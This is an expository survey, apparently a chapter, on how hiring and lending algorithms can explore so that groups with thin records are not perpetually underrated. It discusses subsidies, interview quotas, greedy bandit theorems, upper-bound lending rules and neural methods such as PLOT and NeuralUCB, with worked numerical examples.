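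Their *hybrid mechanism* stops paying once the data are good enough. For each candidate, it compares the subsidy with a threshold, a × σ × ‖θ‖, where σ is the standard deviation of the features, ‖θ‖ is the length of the vector of estimated weights for the candidate's group, and a is a number the government chooses. The product σ‖θ‖ is the standard deviation of predicted skill among candidates from that group. With a = 1, the value used in the simulations, the government pays the full subsidy while the uncertainty about a candidate exceeds this standard deviation, and nothing after that.

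The threshold works because ordinary variation between candidates can then provide the exploration. When the uncertainty is smaller than the usual spread between candidates, a minority candidate is often strong enough, or the rivals weak enough, that the firm hires from the minority without a subsidy. Komiyama and Noda prove that, given the same records, the hybrid rule hires each candidate with at least a fixed fraction of the probability under the UCB rule. Expected regret stays of the order of √N, while the total subsidy is roughly constant, growing no faster than a power of log N. In their simulations, the hybrid rule had slightly lower regret than the full UCB rule, probably because it hired fewer minority candidates just to learn about them.

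A simpler policy would require a fixed number of trial hires and then leave firms alone. In the simulations, it took at least 50 trial hires to make perpetual underestimation uncommon, and the hybrid mechanism cost less than a trial with even 20. The hybrid mechanism spends money only where the records are thin, whereas a fixed trial takes candidates at random. It also has the advantage of using the data to determine when to stop. Komiyama and Noda cite a laboratory experiment in which the effects of affirmative action soon faded if the policy ended before people had changed their beliefs.

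The comparison with fixed trials used a *cost-saving* subsidy, which pays a firm just enough to make it hire the candidate whom the rule recommends. In the example above, 0.4 or slightly more would have been enough to make the firm choose the minority candidate. Firms that already prefer the recommended candidate need no subsidy. This is the cheapest way to carry out any given hiring rule. But to calculate the subsidy, the government has to know the features of the candidates whom the firm turned down, and Komiyama and Noda doubt that it could find these out.

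A US tax credit for employers who hire people facing significant barriers to employment, such as a felony record or long unemployment, gives some reason for caution. *Screening Workers with Affirmative Action* (2026) cites a study in which eligibility had no measurable effect on hiring, earnings or retention, and about 96% of the subsidised hires would have happened anyway. Employers changed their paperwork to claim the money, but fewer than a tenth reported changing their hiring standards.

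This casts doubt on Komiyama and Noda's assumption that firms respond to any subsidy large enough to change the ranking of candidates. It doesn't refute them, because the tax credit depends on which category a worker belongs to, not on how much employers already know about similar workers. *Screening Workers with Affirmative Action* adds that employers may not respond either because something prevents them or because treating all applicants alike is their best policy.

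### Interview quotas

The *Rooney Rule* needs no subsidy. An employer has to interview a minority candidate but may hire whomever it likes. The rule began in American football, where the National Football League required teams to interview ethnic-minority candidates for head coach and other senior jobs. It is named after Dan Rooney, who chaired the league's diversity committee. Companies including Amazon and Facebook later adopted versions of it.

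To analyse the rule, Komiyama and Noda add an interview stage to their model. A firm picks two finalists on paper, learns more about each at the interview, and then hires one. Under the greedy rule, interviews don't help an underrated group, because its candidates look too weak on paper to be invited. Perpetual underestimation still has a substantial chance of occurring, though for a thousand hires this now requires fourteen majority candidates per vacancy instead of ten.

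Under the Rooney Rule, one finalist comes from each group. If the minority finalist does well enough at the interview, the firm hires them despite the low prediction, and its records on the group start to grow. This happens faster when interviews reveal more. If an interview adds little to the application, the minority finalist almost never overtakes the other one, and the group stays underrated. In the simulations, the rule worked well only when interviews were informative.

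The rule also has a lasting drawback. With ten majority and two minority candidates of equal average skill, the two best candidates both come from the majority for about 68% of vacancies. In those cases, the rule makes firms interview someone weaker on paper instead of the second-best candidate, even if they know the true weights. Regret, measured against a free choice of finalists, therefore grows in proportion to the number of hires, as it does when the minority is shut out. Komiyama and Noda acknowledge that the rule can treat skilled majority candidates unfairly.

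Here too, they favour a temporary measure. In a simulation that applied the rule to the first 100 hires and then dropped it, regret was lower and hiring was fairer. By then the records on the minority were good enough for the greedy rule to work.

Their case for the Rooney Rule doesn't assume that firms are prejudiced. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2018 that the rule can also improve an employer's choices when the recruiter is unconsciously biased against a group. If a firm has both too little data and a biased recruiter, using the rule only until the data suffice would solve only the first problem, since the recruiter could still misjudge candidates however good the records were.

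### When the greedy rule learns without exploring

Chance differences between candidates kept the group from staying underrated in the balanced market, and several results show that such differences can make deliberate exploration unnecessary. This would be especially helpful in medicine, where the current patient bears the risk of exploring.

Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, consider a setting where people arrive one at a time and each receives one of two treatments. Each treatment has its own weights on a person's features, so the better treatment depends on the person. The greedy rule in effect draws a boundary through the space of features and assigns a different treatment on each side. The boundary moves as the estimates change.

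Bastani and colleagues require *covariate diversity*, which means that wherever this boundary lies, enough people fall on each side of it and those people differ from one another in every direction. Both treatments then keep producing useful data, whatever the firm or doctor currently believes, and all the weights converge to their true values. Under this and some standard assumptions, the regret of the greedy rule grows only logarithmically with the number of people, and no rule can achieve a lower order of growth.

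The condition fails if the model includes a constant term for each treatment, as statistical models usually do. One treatment can then look better than the other for everybody, in which case the greedy rule never tries the other treatment again. The employer at the beginning of this section is an extreme case, since it saw no features and estimated only the constant.

Even without covariate diversity, or with more than two treatments, the greedy rule may succeed by luck. Bastani and colleagues derive a lower limit on the probability, which rises when outcomes are less noisy, when the differences between treatments are larger, or when there are more initial data. All of these make it less likely that the rule will discard a good option early. But a decision-maker can't usually tell in advance whether it will be lucky, so they propose a rule called Greedy-First, which works in three steps:

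1. It follows the greedy rule for a set number of decisions.
2. After each further decision, it checks whether the data on every treatment are growing fast enough in the direction where they are thinnest.
3. If they aren't, it switches for good to a rule that explores.

The check in the second step uses the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix of past features, much like the matrix LinUCB uses for its bonus. In the earlier example of a firm with 90 hires from two common combinations of education and experience and 10 from the mixed ones, the eigenvalues are 180 and 20. The smaller one reflects how little the firm knows about how people with the mixed combinations perform. Greedy-First keeps regret logarithmic even without the diversity condition. When the condition holds and there are two treatments, it will very probably never explore.

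A larger empirical comparison also favours greedy rules. Bastani and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which Bietti and others ran bandit algorithms on 524 public datasets from medicine, language processing and other fields. The greedy rule had lower regret than a wide range of exploring algorithms on more than 400 of the datasets.

In hiring, unlike in this setting, the options are people with features of their own. *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit* (Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) covers that case. In its model, an adversary chooses all the candidates' features to do the most harm, and then a little random variation is added to every feature. The cases where the greedy rule does very badly depend on precise feature values, so this small variation is enough to disrupt them.

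If the candidates share one set of weights, the greedy rule needs no initial data, and its regret after T decisions is at most of the order of √T. This bound is inversely proportional to the square of the added variation's standard deviation, so halving the standard deviation quadruples the bound. If each option has its own weights, the rule needs a *warm start*, meaning some initial observations of every option. The number required doesn't grow with T, but it grows as the variation shrinks. Kannan and colleagues construct simple cases in which the greedy rule, without a sufficient warm start, has a constant chance of never recovering.

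Employers who use a separate regression for each group are in the second situation. Komiyama and Noda calculated that the theorem would require a warm start of more than 1,000 observations in their simulations, as many as there were hires altogether. This requirement is evidently too strict, since about 50 trial hires helped a great deal in practice. But an employer could not use the theorem to justify skipping exploration.

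Raghavan and colleagues get a stronger result for a single set of weights. They assume the features come from a fixed distribution with a little random variation added, and the greedy rule updates its estimates in batches. The rule's expected regret then nearly matches that of any other algorithm on the same problem and is at most on the order of T^(1/3). For a million decisions, T^(1/3) is 100, while √T is 1,000.

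Their proof shows that varied data can stand in for data the rule never collected. If a candidate's features lie exactly halfway between those of two earlier hires, the average of the two hires' outcomes is an unbiased prediction for this candidate, and it is less noisy than a real outcome would be. With a large enough batch of varied hires, the greedy rule can imitate the result of any choice an exploring algorithm might have made. Raghavan and colleagues also show that the presence of a majority can make an exploring algorithm serve a minority worse. By the same argument, the greedy rule nearly eliminates that harm under the proof's conditions.

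*Structured Linear Contextual Bandits* (2020) extends this work to models whose weights have known structure, and again finds that a greedy rule is enough when the features vary randomly.

### Do applicants vary enough?

These theorems were not written with job applicants in mind, and several of their conditions look doubtful for hiring. The most important of these is that the same weights apply to everyone. If an employer judges all applicants by one regression, it learns about minority applicants from all its hires, and the results of Kannan, Raghavan and their colleagues give it some reason to expect the greedy rule to work. It cannot rely on those results if it fits a separate model for each group.

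Every feature also has to vary randomly. The proofs for competing candidates add a continuous disturbance to each number, which suits test scores and years of experience but not a licence or a degree, which a candidate either has or doesn't. Covariate diversity is more lenient and allows some kinds of yes/no features. Features also often occur together. If nearly everyone with a certain degree has also done the same kind of internship, the firm can't separate the value of the degree from that of the internship, however many people it hires.

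The theorems also assume that the added variation changes the expected outcome as well as the application. An applicant who scores higher because of a good night's sleep won't do the job correspondingly better. Such luck may still help an underrated group by getting some of its members hired, but the proofs don't cover it.

Competition for places can also keep a group underrated. A lender that can approve everyone above a cutoff learns about the group whenever one of its members has a strong enough application, but an employer with one vacancy learns only if that member also beats every other candidate. This is why the minority in Komiyama and Noda's model could remain shut out even though its members varied as much as the majority. Kannan and colleagues' result for separate weights doesn't contradict this, because it requires a warm start, which the minority never had.

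The case for the greedy rule is therefore strongest for a large employer that uses one model for everybody, fills many vacancies at a time, and has informative scores on which every group varies widely. It is weakest for a small firm that gets one minority applicant among twenty and reads that applicant's references by a separate standard. Many employers fall in between and could apply the check from Greedy-First to each group's records to see whether the data are still growing in every direction. If the check fails, the employer has to hire more people from the group to find out whether it is underrated or does less well in the job.

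## Accepting applicants on the upper end of the prediction

A lender can build exploration into each decision by judging applicants on the highest repayment rate consistent with its data. Under a simple rule from Lee and colleagues, the lender accepts an applicant if the predicted chance of repayment, plus half the width of the interval around it, is above the lender's threshold. Whether this compensates the applicant depends on how uncertainty was hurting them.

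### How uncertainty counts against an applicant

A cautious decision-maker marks people down for uncertainty. In *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, Aigner and Cain (1977) describe an employer who dislikes risk and values a worker at their predicted skill minus a discount that grows with the variance around the prediction. If tests are less reliable for black workers than for white workers, this employer pays black workers less on average even when the two groups are equally skilled. Accepting people only if the lower end of the interval around their prediction clears the threshold has the same effect.

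Aigner and Cain doubted that risk aversion could explain wage gaps of 10 to 30% between workers with the same schooling. A large firm can absorb a few bad hires, and less risk-averse employers would bid up the wages of underpaid workers. A large wage discount would also make it profitable to develop better tests. A bank can absorb some bad loans in the same way, because defaults due to bad luck average out over thousands of loans. But if it has misjudged a whole group, the losses on its loans to that group don't average out.

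Uncertainty can also lower the prediction itself. In Phelps's 1972 model, an employer has a test score for each worker and predicts skill as

(1 − γ) × group average + γ × own score,

where γ is the test's reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in skill. Take a worker who scores 80 in a group with an average of 50. With a reliability of 0.9 the prediction is 77, and with a reliability of 0.5 it is only 65. If the employer also thinks that the group's average is 40, the prediction drops to 60.

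This isn't irrational, since a high score on an unreliable test is often partly luck. Aigner and Cain point out that it needn't lower a group's average pay either, because low scorers gain as much from the pull towards the average as high scorers lose. But those gains disappear when an employer hires only high scorers. Suppose skill has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 in both groups, and the employer hires everyone with a predicted skill of at least 60. It then hires about 15% of the group with the reliable test and 8% of the other. With a cutoff of 40, it hires about 85% of the first group and 92% of the second, so a lender that approves most applicants could favour the group it knows less about.

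The order also reverses if the employer picks the highest scores without correcting for their noise, the case analysed in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020). In the same example, accepting raw scores of at least 60 selects about 17% of the group with the reliable test and 24% of the group with the unreliable one, because noise produces more extreme scores. Emelianov and colleagues prove that requiring equal selection rates then raises the average quality of those selected. Adding an upper bound to uncorrected scores would favour the noisier group even more.

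Finally, a lender that refuses an applicant can't find out that it was wrong. Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, illustrate this with FICO credit scores and a hypothetical new bank that breaks even if 70% of its loans are repaid. The bank first lends only to applicants above some score, then fits a logistic regression to the repayments and lends according to the model. When the initial cutoff was 650 or higher, the model's decisions were essentially useless, however much data the bank had collected. Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that a bank that starts out too strict never reaches the best policy if each updated policy accepts only people the previous one would have accepted.

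### Thin files and few similar borrowers

The best evidence that credit scores are less informative for some groups comes from Blattner and Nelson's *How Costly is Noise?* (2021). They linked credit reports for 50 million US consumers to mortgage records and checked how well scores at the time of a mortgage application predicted later default. For people whose applications had failed, they looked at defaults on other debts, such as car loans. The scores did 7 to 9% worse for minority and low-income applicants on a standard measure of how well a score separates people who default from those who don't.

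Neither training a separate model for each group nor using more advanced machine learning helped much. Differences in the credit files explained about half of the gap. Disadvantaged applicants more often had few loans on file, a short credit history or little variety in loan types. Stanford GSB adds in its summary of the research that people with thin files were especially hard to assess if they also had one or two blemishes. The rest of the gap seems to reflect real differences in how predictable default is, which might arise if some people's incomes depend more on the state of the economy.

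Blattner and Nelson then estimated a model of mortgage lending in which they could make the scores equally precise for everyone. Doing so cut the gaps in approval rates by up to half. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants were loans that had been inefficient to refuse. Blattner and Nelson also expect the problem to perpetuate itself, because someone who can't get credit now will have less of a credit history later.

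An upper bound gives applicants with thin files little benefit of the doubt if the lender already has data on many similar borrowers. If a bank has lent to 8,400 people with thin files and 68% of them repaid, it knows that rate to within about one percentage point. The next applicant with a thin file may be an excellent risk, and the bank can't tell, but the interval around the prediction is narrow, so the bonus is tiny.

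Such an applicant needs the bank to know more about them, such as their record of paying rent. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on measuring uncertainty, explains that recording more useful features per person reduces aleatoric uncertainty on average. *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* (2020) describes a similar limit in university admissions. If applications reveal less about one group, even affirmative action can't fully solve the problem, because the university still doesn't know which of the group's members are best qualified.

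So the upper-bound rule would probably do little about the gap that Blattner and Nelson measured. It is better suited to a lender with few past borrowers of a particular kind, such as a small bank entering a new market.

### How the delta method gives the interval

Lee and colleagues use logistic regression, in which the repayment probability p is the logistic function of z, the weighted sum of the applicant's features x. The bank estimated the weights from past borrowers, so they contain some error, and the half-width has to reflect the resulting error in p.

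1. The estimated uncertainty about the weights is the matrix (X′WX)⁻¹. Each row of X holds one past borrower's features, and W has that borrower's p(1 − p) on its diagonal.
2. The variance of the applicant's z is then x′(X′WX)⁻¹x, which has the same form as the expression under the root in LinUCB and is likewise large for unusual combinations of features.
3. The logistic curve has slope p(1 − p), so a small error in z produces an error about p(1 − p) times as large in p.
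4. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval.

The result is

Δ = 1.96 × p(1 − p) × √(x′(X′WX)⁻¹x).

The third step, the *delta method*, treats the curve as a straight line near the estimate. If the model has only a constant and no features, the formula reduces to the usual 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of past borrowers. A prediction of 0.68 ± 0.10 therefore corresponds to about 84 similar borrowers, and 0.68 ± 0.01 to about 8,400.

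The approximation is good for groups of this size. For 0.68 ± 0.10, calculating the interval for z and converting its ends to probabilities gives 0.57 to 0.77 instead of 0.58 to 0.78. It fails for very small groups. If a bank has made three loans to some group and all three defaulted, the simple formula gives a half-width of zero, so the group gets no bonus even though the bank knows very little about it. The formula also gives an ordinary regression interval, which is too narrow when past results influenced whom the bank lent to.

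Even a correct interval covers only part of what a lender doesn't know. Lee and colleagues distinguish six kinds of uncertainty. They regard four as global, because they affect the whole system, and two as local, because they differ between applicants or groups.

| Kind of uncertainty | Question for a lender | Does Δ include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Desired state | Which existing inequalities should the bank try to correct? | No |
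| Representation | Do past borrowers resemble today's applicants? | Only through the number of similar borrowers |
| Measurement | Do the recorded features measure what they should? | No |
| Model | Are the type of model and its weights right? | The weights only |
| Prediction | How uncertain is this applicant's repayment probability? | Yes, if the model is right |
| Feedback | Would the people whom the bank refused have repaid? | Only through similar borrowers |

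If a bank's records systematically understate one group's income, more data will produce a narrow interval around the wrong number. The group will then lose its bonus without ever having been assessed fairly.

### Three applicants and a threshold

Suppose a bank gains 3 on a repaid loan and loses 7 on a default. If p is the probability of repayment, the bank's expected profit on a loan is 3p − 7(1 − p), or 10p − 7. It breaks even at p = 0.70 and uses that as its threshold. Three people apply.

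| Applicant | Prediction | Lower-bound rule | Point-estimate rule | Upper-bound rule | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.74 ± 0.02 | Accept (0.72) | Accept | Accept (0.76) | +0.40 |
| B | 0.68 ± 0.10 | Refuse (0.58) | Refuse | Accept (0.78) | −0.20 |
| C | 0.68 ± 0.01 | Refuse (0.67) | Refuse | Refuse (0.69) | −0.20 |

The lower-bound and point-estimate rules lead to the same decisions for these three. They would lead to different decisions for someone at 0.74 ± 0.10, who has an expected profit of 0.40 and would be accepted under the point-estimate rule but rejected under the lower-bound rule.

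Accepting B costs the bank 0.20 on average, but teaches it about people like B. A loan to C would cost the same and teach the bank almost nothing. Whether B's loan is worth the cost depends on how many similar people will apply later. If the bank's uncertainty about B's group is a bell curve centred on 0.68, there is about a 35% chance that the group's true repayment rate is above 0.70. A hundred loans to the group would cost 20 on average. The better estimate would be worth about 0.07 for each later applicant, because the bank could keep lending if the rate turned out to be above 0.70 and stop if it didn't. The experiment would pay for itself if about 280 more people like B applied afterwards, or fewer if the bank could end it early.

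Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, derives the best policy for a lender that can't distinguish between its applicants and values present profit more than future profit. The lender accepts applicants while their estimated repayment rate is above a threshold, which starts below the break-even rate and rises towards it as outcomes accumulate. This is good support for leniency towards little-known groups. But in Wei's model the right amount of leniency depends on how much the lender values future profit. A 95% interval doesn't depend on that, so the upper-bound rule would accept B even if nobody like B were ever going to apply again.

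The benefit of leniency is easiest to see when a bank has just started lending to a group. Suppose it has made ten loans to the group, uses the simple formula, and counts a tie as a pass.

| Rule | Repaid loans needed out of 10 | Chance of dropping a group that repays 75% | Chance of keeping a group that repays 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 9 | 76% | 9% |
| Point estimate | 7 | 22% | 51% |
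| Upper bound | 4 | 0.4% | 97% |

The upper-bound rule almost never drops the good group at this stage, but it almost always keeps lending to the bad one, at an average loss of 0.50 per loan. These further loans narrow the interval, so the bank will eventually stop lending to that group. But a group that the rule has dropped may not get a second chance, because an interval at a fixed 95% level doesn't change until new data arrive from other borrowers. UCB1, by contrast, slowly raises the bonus of an option that nobody chooses.

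So far, lending to B has not hurt A, but if the bank can make only one loan and picks the highest upper bound, B gets it. The bank gives up an expected 0.60, and A is turned down even though the lower end of A's interval is above B's estimate. By the same bell-curve reasoning, there is only about one chance in eight that B is the better risk, and in the other cases the choice violates meritocratic fairness. Lee and colleagues also describe a milder rule for such comparisons, which selects B in proportion to the probability that B would outperform A, so B would get the loan about one time in eight.

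### Removing a penalty or adding a preference

Lee and colleagues argue that someone from a minority group shouldn't suffer for the model's uncertainty, especially if past exclusion caused that uncertainty. They distinguish their adjustment from affirmative action because it depends on uncertainty and not on group membership.

A lower-bound rule penalizes applicants whose predictions are uncertain. An upper-bound rule removes that penalty, but it also favors those applicants over others with the same point estimate. B and C have the same predicted repayment rate and the same expected loss, but only B gets a loan. C could reasonably object to being turned down because the lender's prediction about them is more certain.

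The best reason to prefer B is that refusing B could leave a mistake about B's whole group uncorrected. The bank already knows how people like C repay, so refusing C wouldn't hide a mistake of that kind. This justifies preferring B as long as the bank still has something to learn, mainly because later applicants benefit. It doesn't mean that B deserves the loan more. The bonus also doesn't reliably go to people who have suffered exclusion. A rich applicant with an unusual career may get a large bonus, while a poor applicant from a group with a long lending record may get none.

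The same answer explains why the bonus should depend only on epistemic uncertainty. The outcome of a single loan is about equally random for B and C, with a standard deviation of 0.47 on a scale where repayment is 1 and default is 0. If the bank added this randomness to the prediction, C would pass as easily as B. Members of a group known from a million loans to repay 30% of the time would also pass, since 0.30 plus a standard deviation of 0.46 is above 0.70. The bank would lose an average of 4 on each of these loans and would keep making them however much data it collected.

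The separation depends on what the application form asks. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that adding features tends to raise epistemic uncertainty, because a more detailed model needs more data. If the bank starts asking about rent payments, C may turn out to belong to a small subgroup with only 84 past borrowers, and C's interval could become as wide as B's. That seems right, since the bank could now learn something new by lending to C. But it also means a bank can change who gets a bonus by changing what it asks.

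### Limiting the cost of exploration

A bank need not accept everyone whose upper bound clears the threshold. Lee and colleagues suggest choosing at random among the applicants whose intervals contain the threshold, or starting with those whose intervals are widest. In the example, only B's interval contains the threshold of 0.70, since A's lies entirely above it and C's entirely below. The bank can also set a budget to limit the number of loans it makes this way. If it chooses at random, two applicants like B may get different decisions by chance, as they may under epsilon-greedy.

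*Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) proposes another option, in which lenders accept some applicants below the usual cutoff but none below a second, lower one. The lower cutoff limits losses, but lenders learn nothing directly about anyone below it.

Kilbertus and colleagues use a *semi-logistic policy*, which has no floor. Each applicant gets a score from a weighted sum of features. The bank accepts everyone with a score of zero or more, and accepts anyone with a negative score s with probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)). This probability is 27% at a score of −1 and about 5% at −3, and it never reaches zero. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) explains that the policy randomizes only below zero because randomly refusing people whom the current model expects to repay would seem wasteful to the bank, and the applicants could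 well contest it.

The bank chooses the weights to maximise profit, possibly minus a penalty for differences between groups, rather than to predict repayment as accurately as possible. To correct for having little data on the people it mostly refuses, it counts each outcome in inverse proportion to the chance of acceptance, so a loan that had a 5% chance of being approved counts twenty times. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that with such policies the data suffice in principle to find the best policy. But the estimates can be very noisy when a few unlikely loans count for so much. Lee and colleagues note that in Kilbertus's experiments the random policies overtook the deterministic one only at the fiftieth step, which could be a long wait for a lender that updates its model every quarter.

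The semi-logistic policy bases the chance of acceptance on the score, regardless of how uncertain the score is, so it is not an upper-bound rule. B and C would have the same chance if they had the same score. This is fairer to C, but the bank spends no more on loans it can learn from than on loans it can't.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* penalises a policy if the people it accepts differ too much from the people it rejects. In a simulated lending market with credit scores from 1 to 10, the method accepted riskier applicants to keep the two groups similar. It matched the fairness of a comparison method that had access to the hidden outcomes, and earned a higher reward.

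### A simulation with synthetic loans

Lee and colleagues compared five lending methods on synthetic data, so they could know what would have happened to refused applicants and add bias in controlled amounts. *Historical bias* made one group's real circumstances worse, and *measurement bias* distorted the records. The simulated bank knew every applicant's outcome in the first quarter, then updated a logistic regression each quarter up to the tenth.

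The baseline method never explored. Three others reserved part of the lending for applicants in an uncertain region between clear acceptance and clear refusal:

- *Naïve exploration* picked them at random.
- *Weighted exploration* favoured those with a higher predicted chance of repayment.
- *Uncertainty-aware exploration* picked at random among those whose intervals contained the threshold.

The fifth method, *counterfactual utility maximisation*, included refused applicants in the quantity that the model was trained to maximise, instead of using a separate exploration step.

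In the main results, with moderate historical and measurement bias, the fifth method reduced the differences between groups much more than the others, with little or no loss of profit. The other four performed about the same, so the intervals added little to random exploration. One possible reason is that the bank accepted everyone in the first quarter, so it had outcomes for every kind of applicant before it refused anyone. The simulation also didn't test accepting everyone whose upper bound clears the threshold, because the method that used intervals drew applicants at random within a budget.

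The results for counterfactual utility are less favourable in the appendix, which covers a much larger range of settings, with over 10,000 combinations and 20,000 applicants in each. It was consistently the least profitable method there, and the most unequal one when a biased proxy replaced applicants' true resources. Weighted exploration was the most profitable in nearly every condition. Weighted and uncertainty-aware exploration both had smaller and less variable gaps in acceptance rates than the baseline, so exploration helped somewhat, but weighted exploration achieved this without using the intervals.

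It is also unclear which group the biases hurt. The text labels the minority 0 and the majority 1, but the equations in the appendix lower the scores of group 1. This may be only a labelling error. If it isn't, the simulation disadvantaged the majority, and its results are weaker evidence about historically excluded borrowers than they seem.

### Counting the loans that the bank never made

Counterfactual utility is meant to count both the profit a bank missed by refusing good borrowers and the losses it avoided by refusing bad ones. Lee and colleagues give two versions of the formula, but neither does exactly this.

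In the first version, refusing someone who would have defaulted earns the gain from a repaid loan (3 in the example), and refusing someone who would have repaid costs the loss from a default (7). These values are reversed, since the first refusal saves the bank 7 and the second makes it miss a gain of 3. Under this formula, accepting an applicant is worth 10p − 7 and refusing is worth 3 − 10p, so the bank should accept whenever p is above 0.50. The cutoff is 0.50 whatever the gain and loss are, even if a default costs a hundred times what a repayment earns. Swapping the two values restores the cutoff of 0.70.

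The simulation maximised the second version. This version uses the predicted repayment probability p in place of the unknown outcome and gives a refused applicant a value of 3p − 7(1 − p), the same as the expected profit from lending to them. If the predictions are right, lending to B or refusing B makes no difference to the total. But the total rises if the model predicts a higher p for the people it refuses. Raising B's prediction from 0.68 to 0.80 changes the value of refusing B from −0.20 to +1.00, and because B never gets a loan, there is no repayment record to check the prediction against. If the training also adjusts these predictions, as the description suggests, it rewards optimism about refused applicants regardless of the evidence.

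This could explain the mixed results. When the records understate how well a group repays, optimism about the people the bank refuses moves the predictions in the right direction. When the features are misleading, the method fills in the missing outcomes with corrupted predictions, and Lee and colleagues explain its failure in that case similarly. Unlike an exploration bonus, the optimism doesn't depend on how much data the bank has.

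Kilbertus and colleagues leave refused applicants out of their objective because nobody can compute a term for them from selective labels, unless it is the same for every refusal. Wei also calls the cost of a rejection unknowable. The omission does no harm if the objective is the bank's own profit. When a refusal counts as zero, refusing an applicant with an expected profit of 0.40 already leaves the bank 0.40 worse off than lending.

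A term for refusals makes more sense if it represents the applicant's loss, such as not being able to buy a home. Suppose society counts refusing someone who would have repaid as a loss of 1. The bank should then lend whenever 10p − 7 is greater than −p, or when p exceeds about 0.64. B and C would both get loans, because this term doesn't depend on what the bank could learn from them.

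## Applying optimism to neural networks and delayed outcomes

When a neural network predicts a 68% chance of repayment, it gives no margin of error. Logistic regression has only one weight per feature, so a bank can calculate how far off the weights might be and use this to put an interval around the prediction. A neural network passes the features through layers of units and can have thousands or millions of weights. Many different settings of these weights fit the past borrowers about equally well but disagree about an unusual applicant. Training produces only one of these settings.

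A network also learns from the people the bank accepted which features to use. If a feature made no difference among them, the network may learn to discard it, and a bonus calculated from the last layer can't take it into account. Pacchiano and colleagues call this *feature blindness* and argue that adding optimism after training is too late to correct it.

### Retraining with a made-up repayment

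Their method, Pseudo-Label Optimism (PLOT), makes the training itself optimistic:

1. The bank accepts everyone in the first batch of applicants and records who repays.
2. For each later batch, it trains a network on the true outcomes so far and finds the applicants whom this network would refuse.
3. It picks some of these at random, adds them to the data with the made-up label "repays", and trains a copy of the network on the enlarged data.
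4. It accepts the applicants in the batch who, according to the copy, are at least 50% likely to repay.
5. It throws away the made-up labels and keeps the true outcomes of the people it accepted.

To see why this favours little-known applicants, replace the network with a model that predicts the average outcome of similar past borrowers.

| Similar past borrowers | Repaid | Prediction | With one made-up repayment | Decision |
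|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 33% | 50% | Accept |
| 10 | 4 | 40% | 45% | Refuse |
| 100 | 40 | 40% | 41% | Refuse |

One made-up repayment matters much more among three real outcomes than among a hundred. Adding W made-up repayments to the records of n borrowers with an average repayment rate of p raises that average by (1 − p) × W/(n + W), which acts as an exploration bonus. If W stays fixed, this bonus shrinks in proportion to 1/n, much faster than the usual 1/√n. With W = 1 and one applicant at a time, the bank gives up on a group once defaults outnumber repayments by two. For a good group that repays 60% of its loans, the made-up repayment lowers the chance of ever being dropped from 67% under the greedy rule to (0.4/0.6)², or 44%, which is still a large risk.

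### A guarantee with strong assumptions

Pacchiano and colleagues prove that PLOT's regret is at most logarithmic if:

- applicants arrive independently from a fixed population, and their features lie within a bounded range;
- the true repayment function is one that the model can represent, and similar applicants have similar chances of repaying;
- nobody is a close call, so every applicant's chance of repaying differs from 50% by at least some fixed gap;
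- the bank decides on one applicant at a time, considers every applicant it would otherwise refuse, and compares each one only with very similar borrowers.

The guarantee also requires a particular weight for the made-up label. The weight depends on the gap, which the bank doesn't know, although Pacchiano and colleagues say that other methods can get around this with a small increase in regret. The weight also grows with the number of decisions. By the 2,000th decision, at 95% confidence, the label has to count as at least 840 repayments. In their experiments, the label counted as one repayment and the comparison included all past borrowers, so the guarantee doesn't cover the version they tested.

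As written, the proof also relies on data that a lender wouldn't have, because both it and the formula for the weight count the outcomes of all similar earlier applicants, including those the bank refused. If the bank can count only the people it accepted, the growing weight of the made-up label keeps catching up with the recorded defaults, so the bank has to keep lending to bad risks. A rough calculation then gives regret of order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, instead of logarithmic regret.

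### Tests on census records, phone calls and digits

The original experiments used three datasets, none of which contains loans. In Adult, a set of census records, the people to accept earn more than $50,000. In Bank, they responded to a marketing campaign, and in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the images to accept show a 5. Pacchiano and colleagues averaged five runs, each with 2,000 batches of 32. They compared PLOT with the greedy rule, epsilon-greedy with a falling ε, and NeuralUCB, which adds a calculated bonus to a network's prediction. PLOT had the lowest regret on MNIST and was competitive on the other two. Among cases the ordinary network would have refused, PLOT was three to five times as likely to accept a good one as a bad one, so it did more than accept cases at random.

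A later comparison was less favourable to PLOT. In *Unbiased Decisions Reduce Regret*, Gal, Singh and colleagues (2023) ran each method 25 times and drew the batches in five ways, whereas the original study had used only one. They also added two credit datasets. PLOT tied with NeuralUCB on average and accepted many bad cases early on.

Gal and colleagues propose AdOpt, a more selective way of assigning made-up labels. It uses a second classifier, trained on a representation of the data in which past borrowers and new applicants are hard to tell apart. On Adult, this classifier found 83% of the people worth accepting, compared with 59% for the greedy network. But only 31% of its acceptances were correct, compared with 78% for the greedy network. AdOpt therefore uses the second classifier only to pick candidates, and PLOT's retraining step determines who is accepted. AdOpt had significantly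 lower regret than PLOT on all four datasets.

In the same experiments, the established methods, including PLOT and NeuralUCB, had markedly different error rates on Adult for white people and for everyone else. The second classifier alone nearly equalised these rates, and AdOpt came closer to doing so than PLOT. So optimism alone didn't give the two groups equal chances, even though it is supposed to prevent mistaken refusals from persisting.

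### Calculating a bonus for a network

NeuralUCB comes from Zhou, Li and Gu (2019), in *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration*. For each applicant, it calculates the gradient g, a list of how much the prediction would change if each weight changed slightly. It then puts g where LinUCB has the applicant's features:

predicted value + γ √(g′ Z⁻¹ g / m).

Z summarises the gradients computed for the people accepted so far, m is the number of units in each layer, and γ sets the size of the bonus. An applicant gets a large bonus if their prediction depends on combinations of weights that past outcomes reveal little about.

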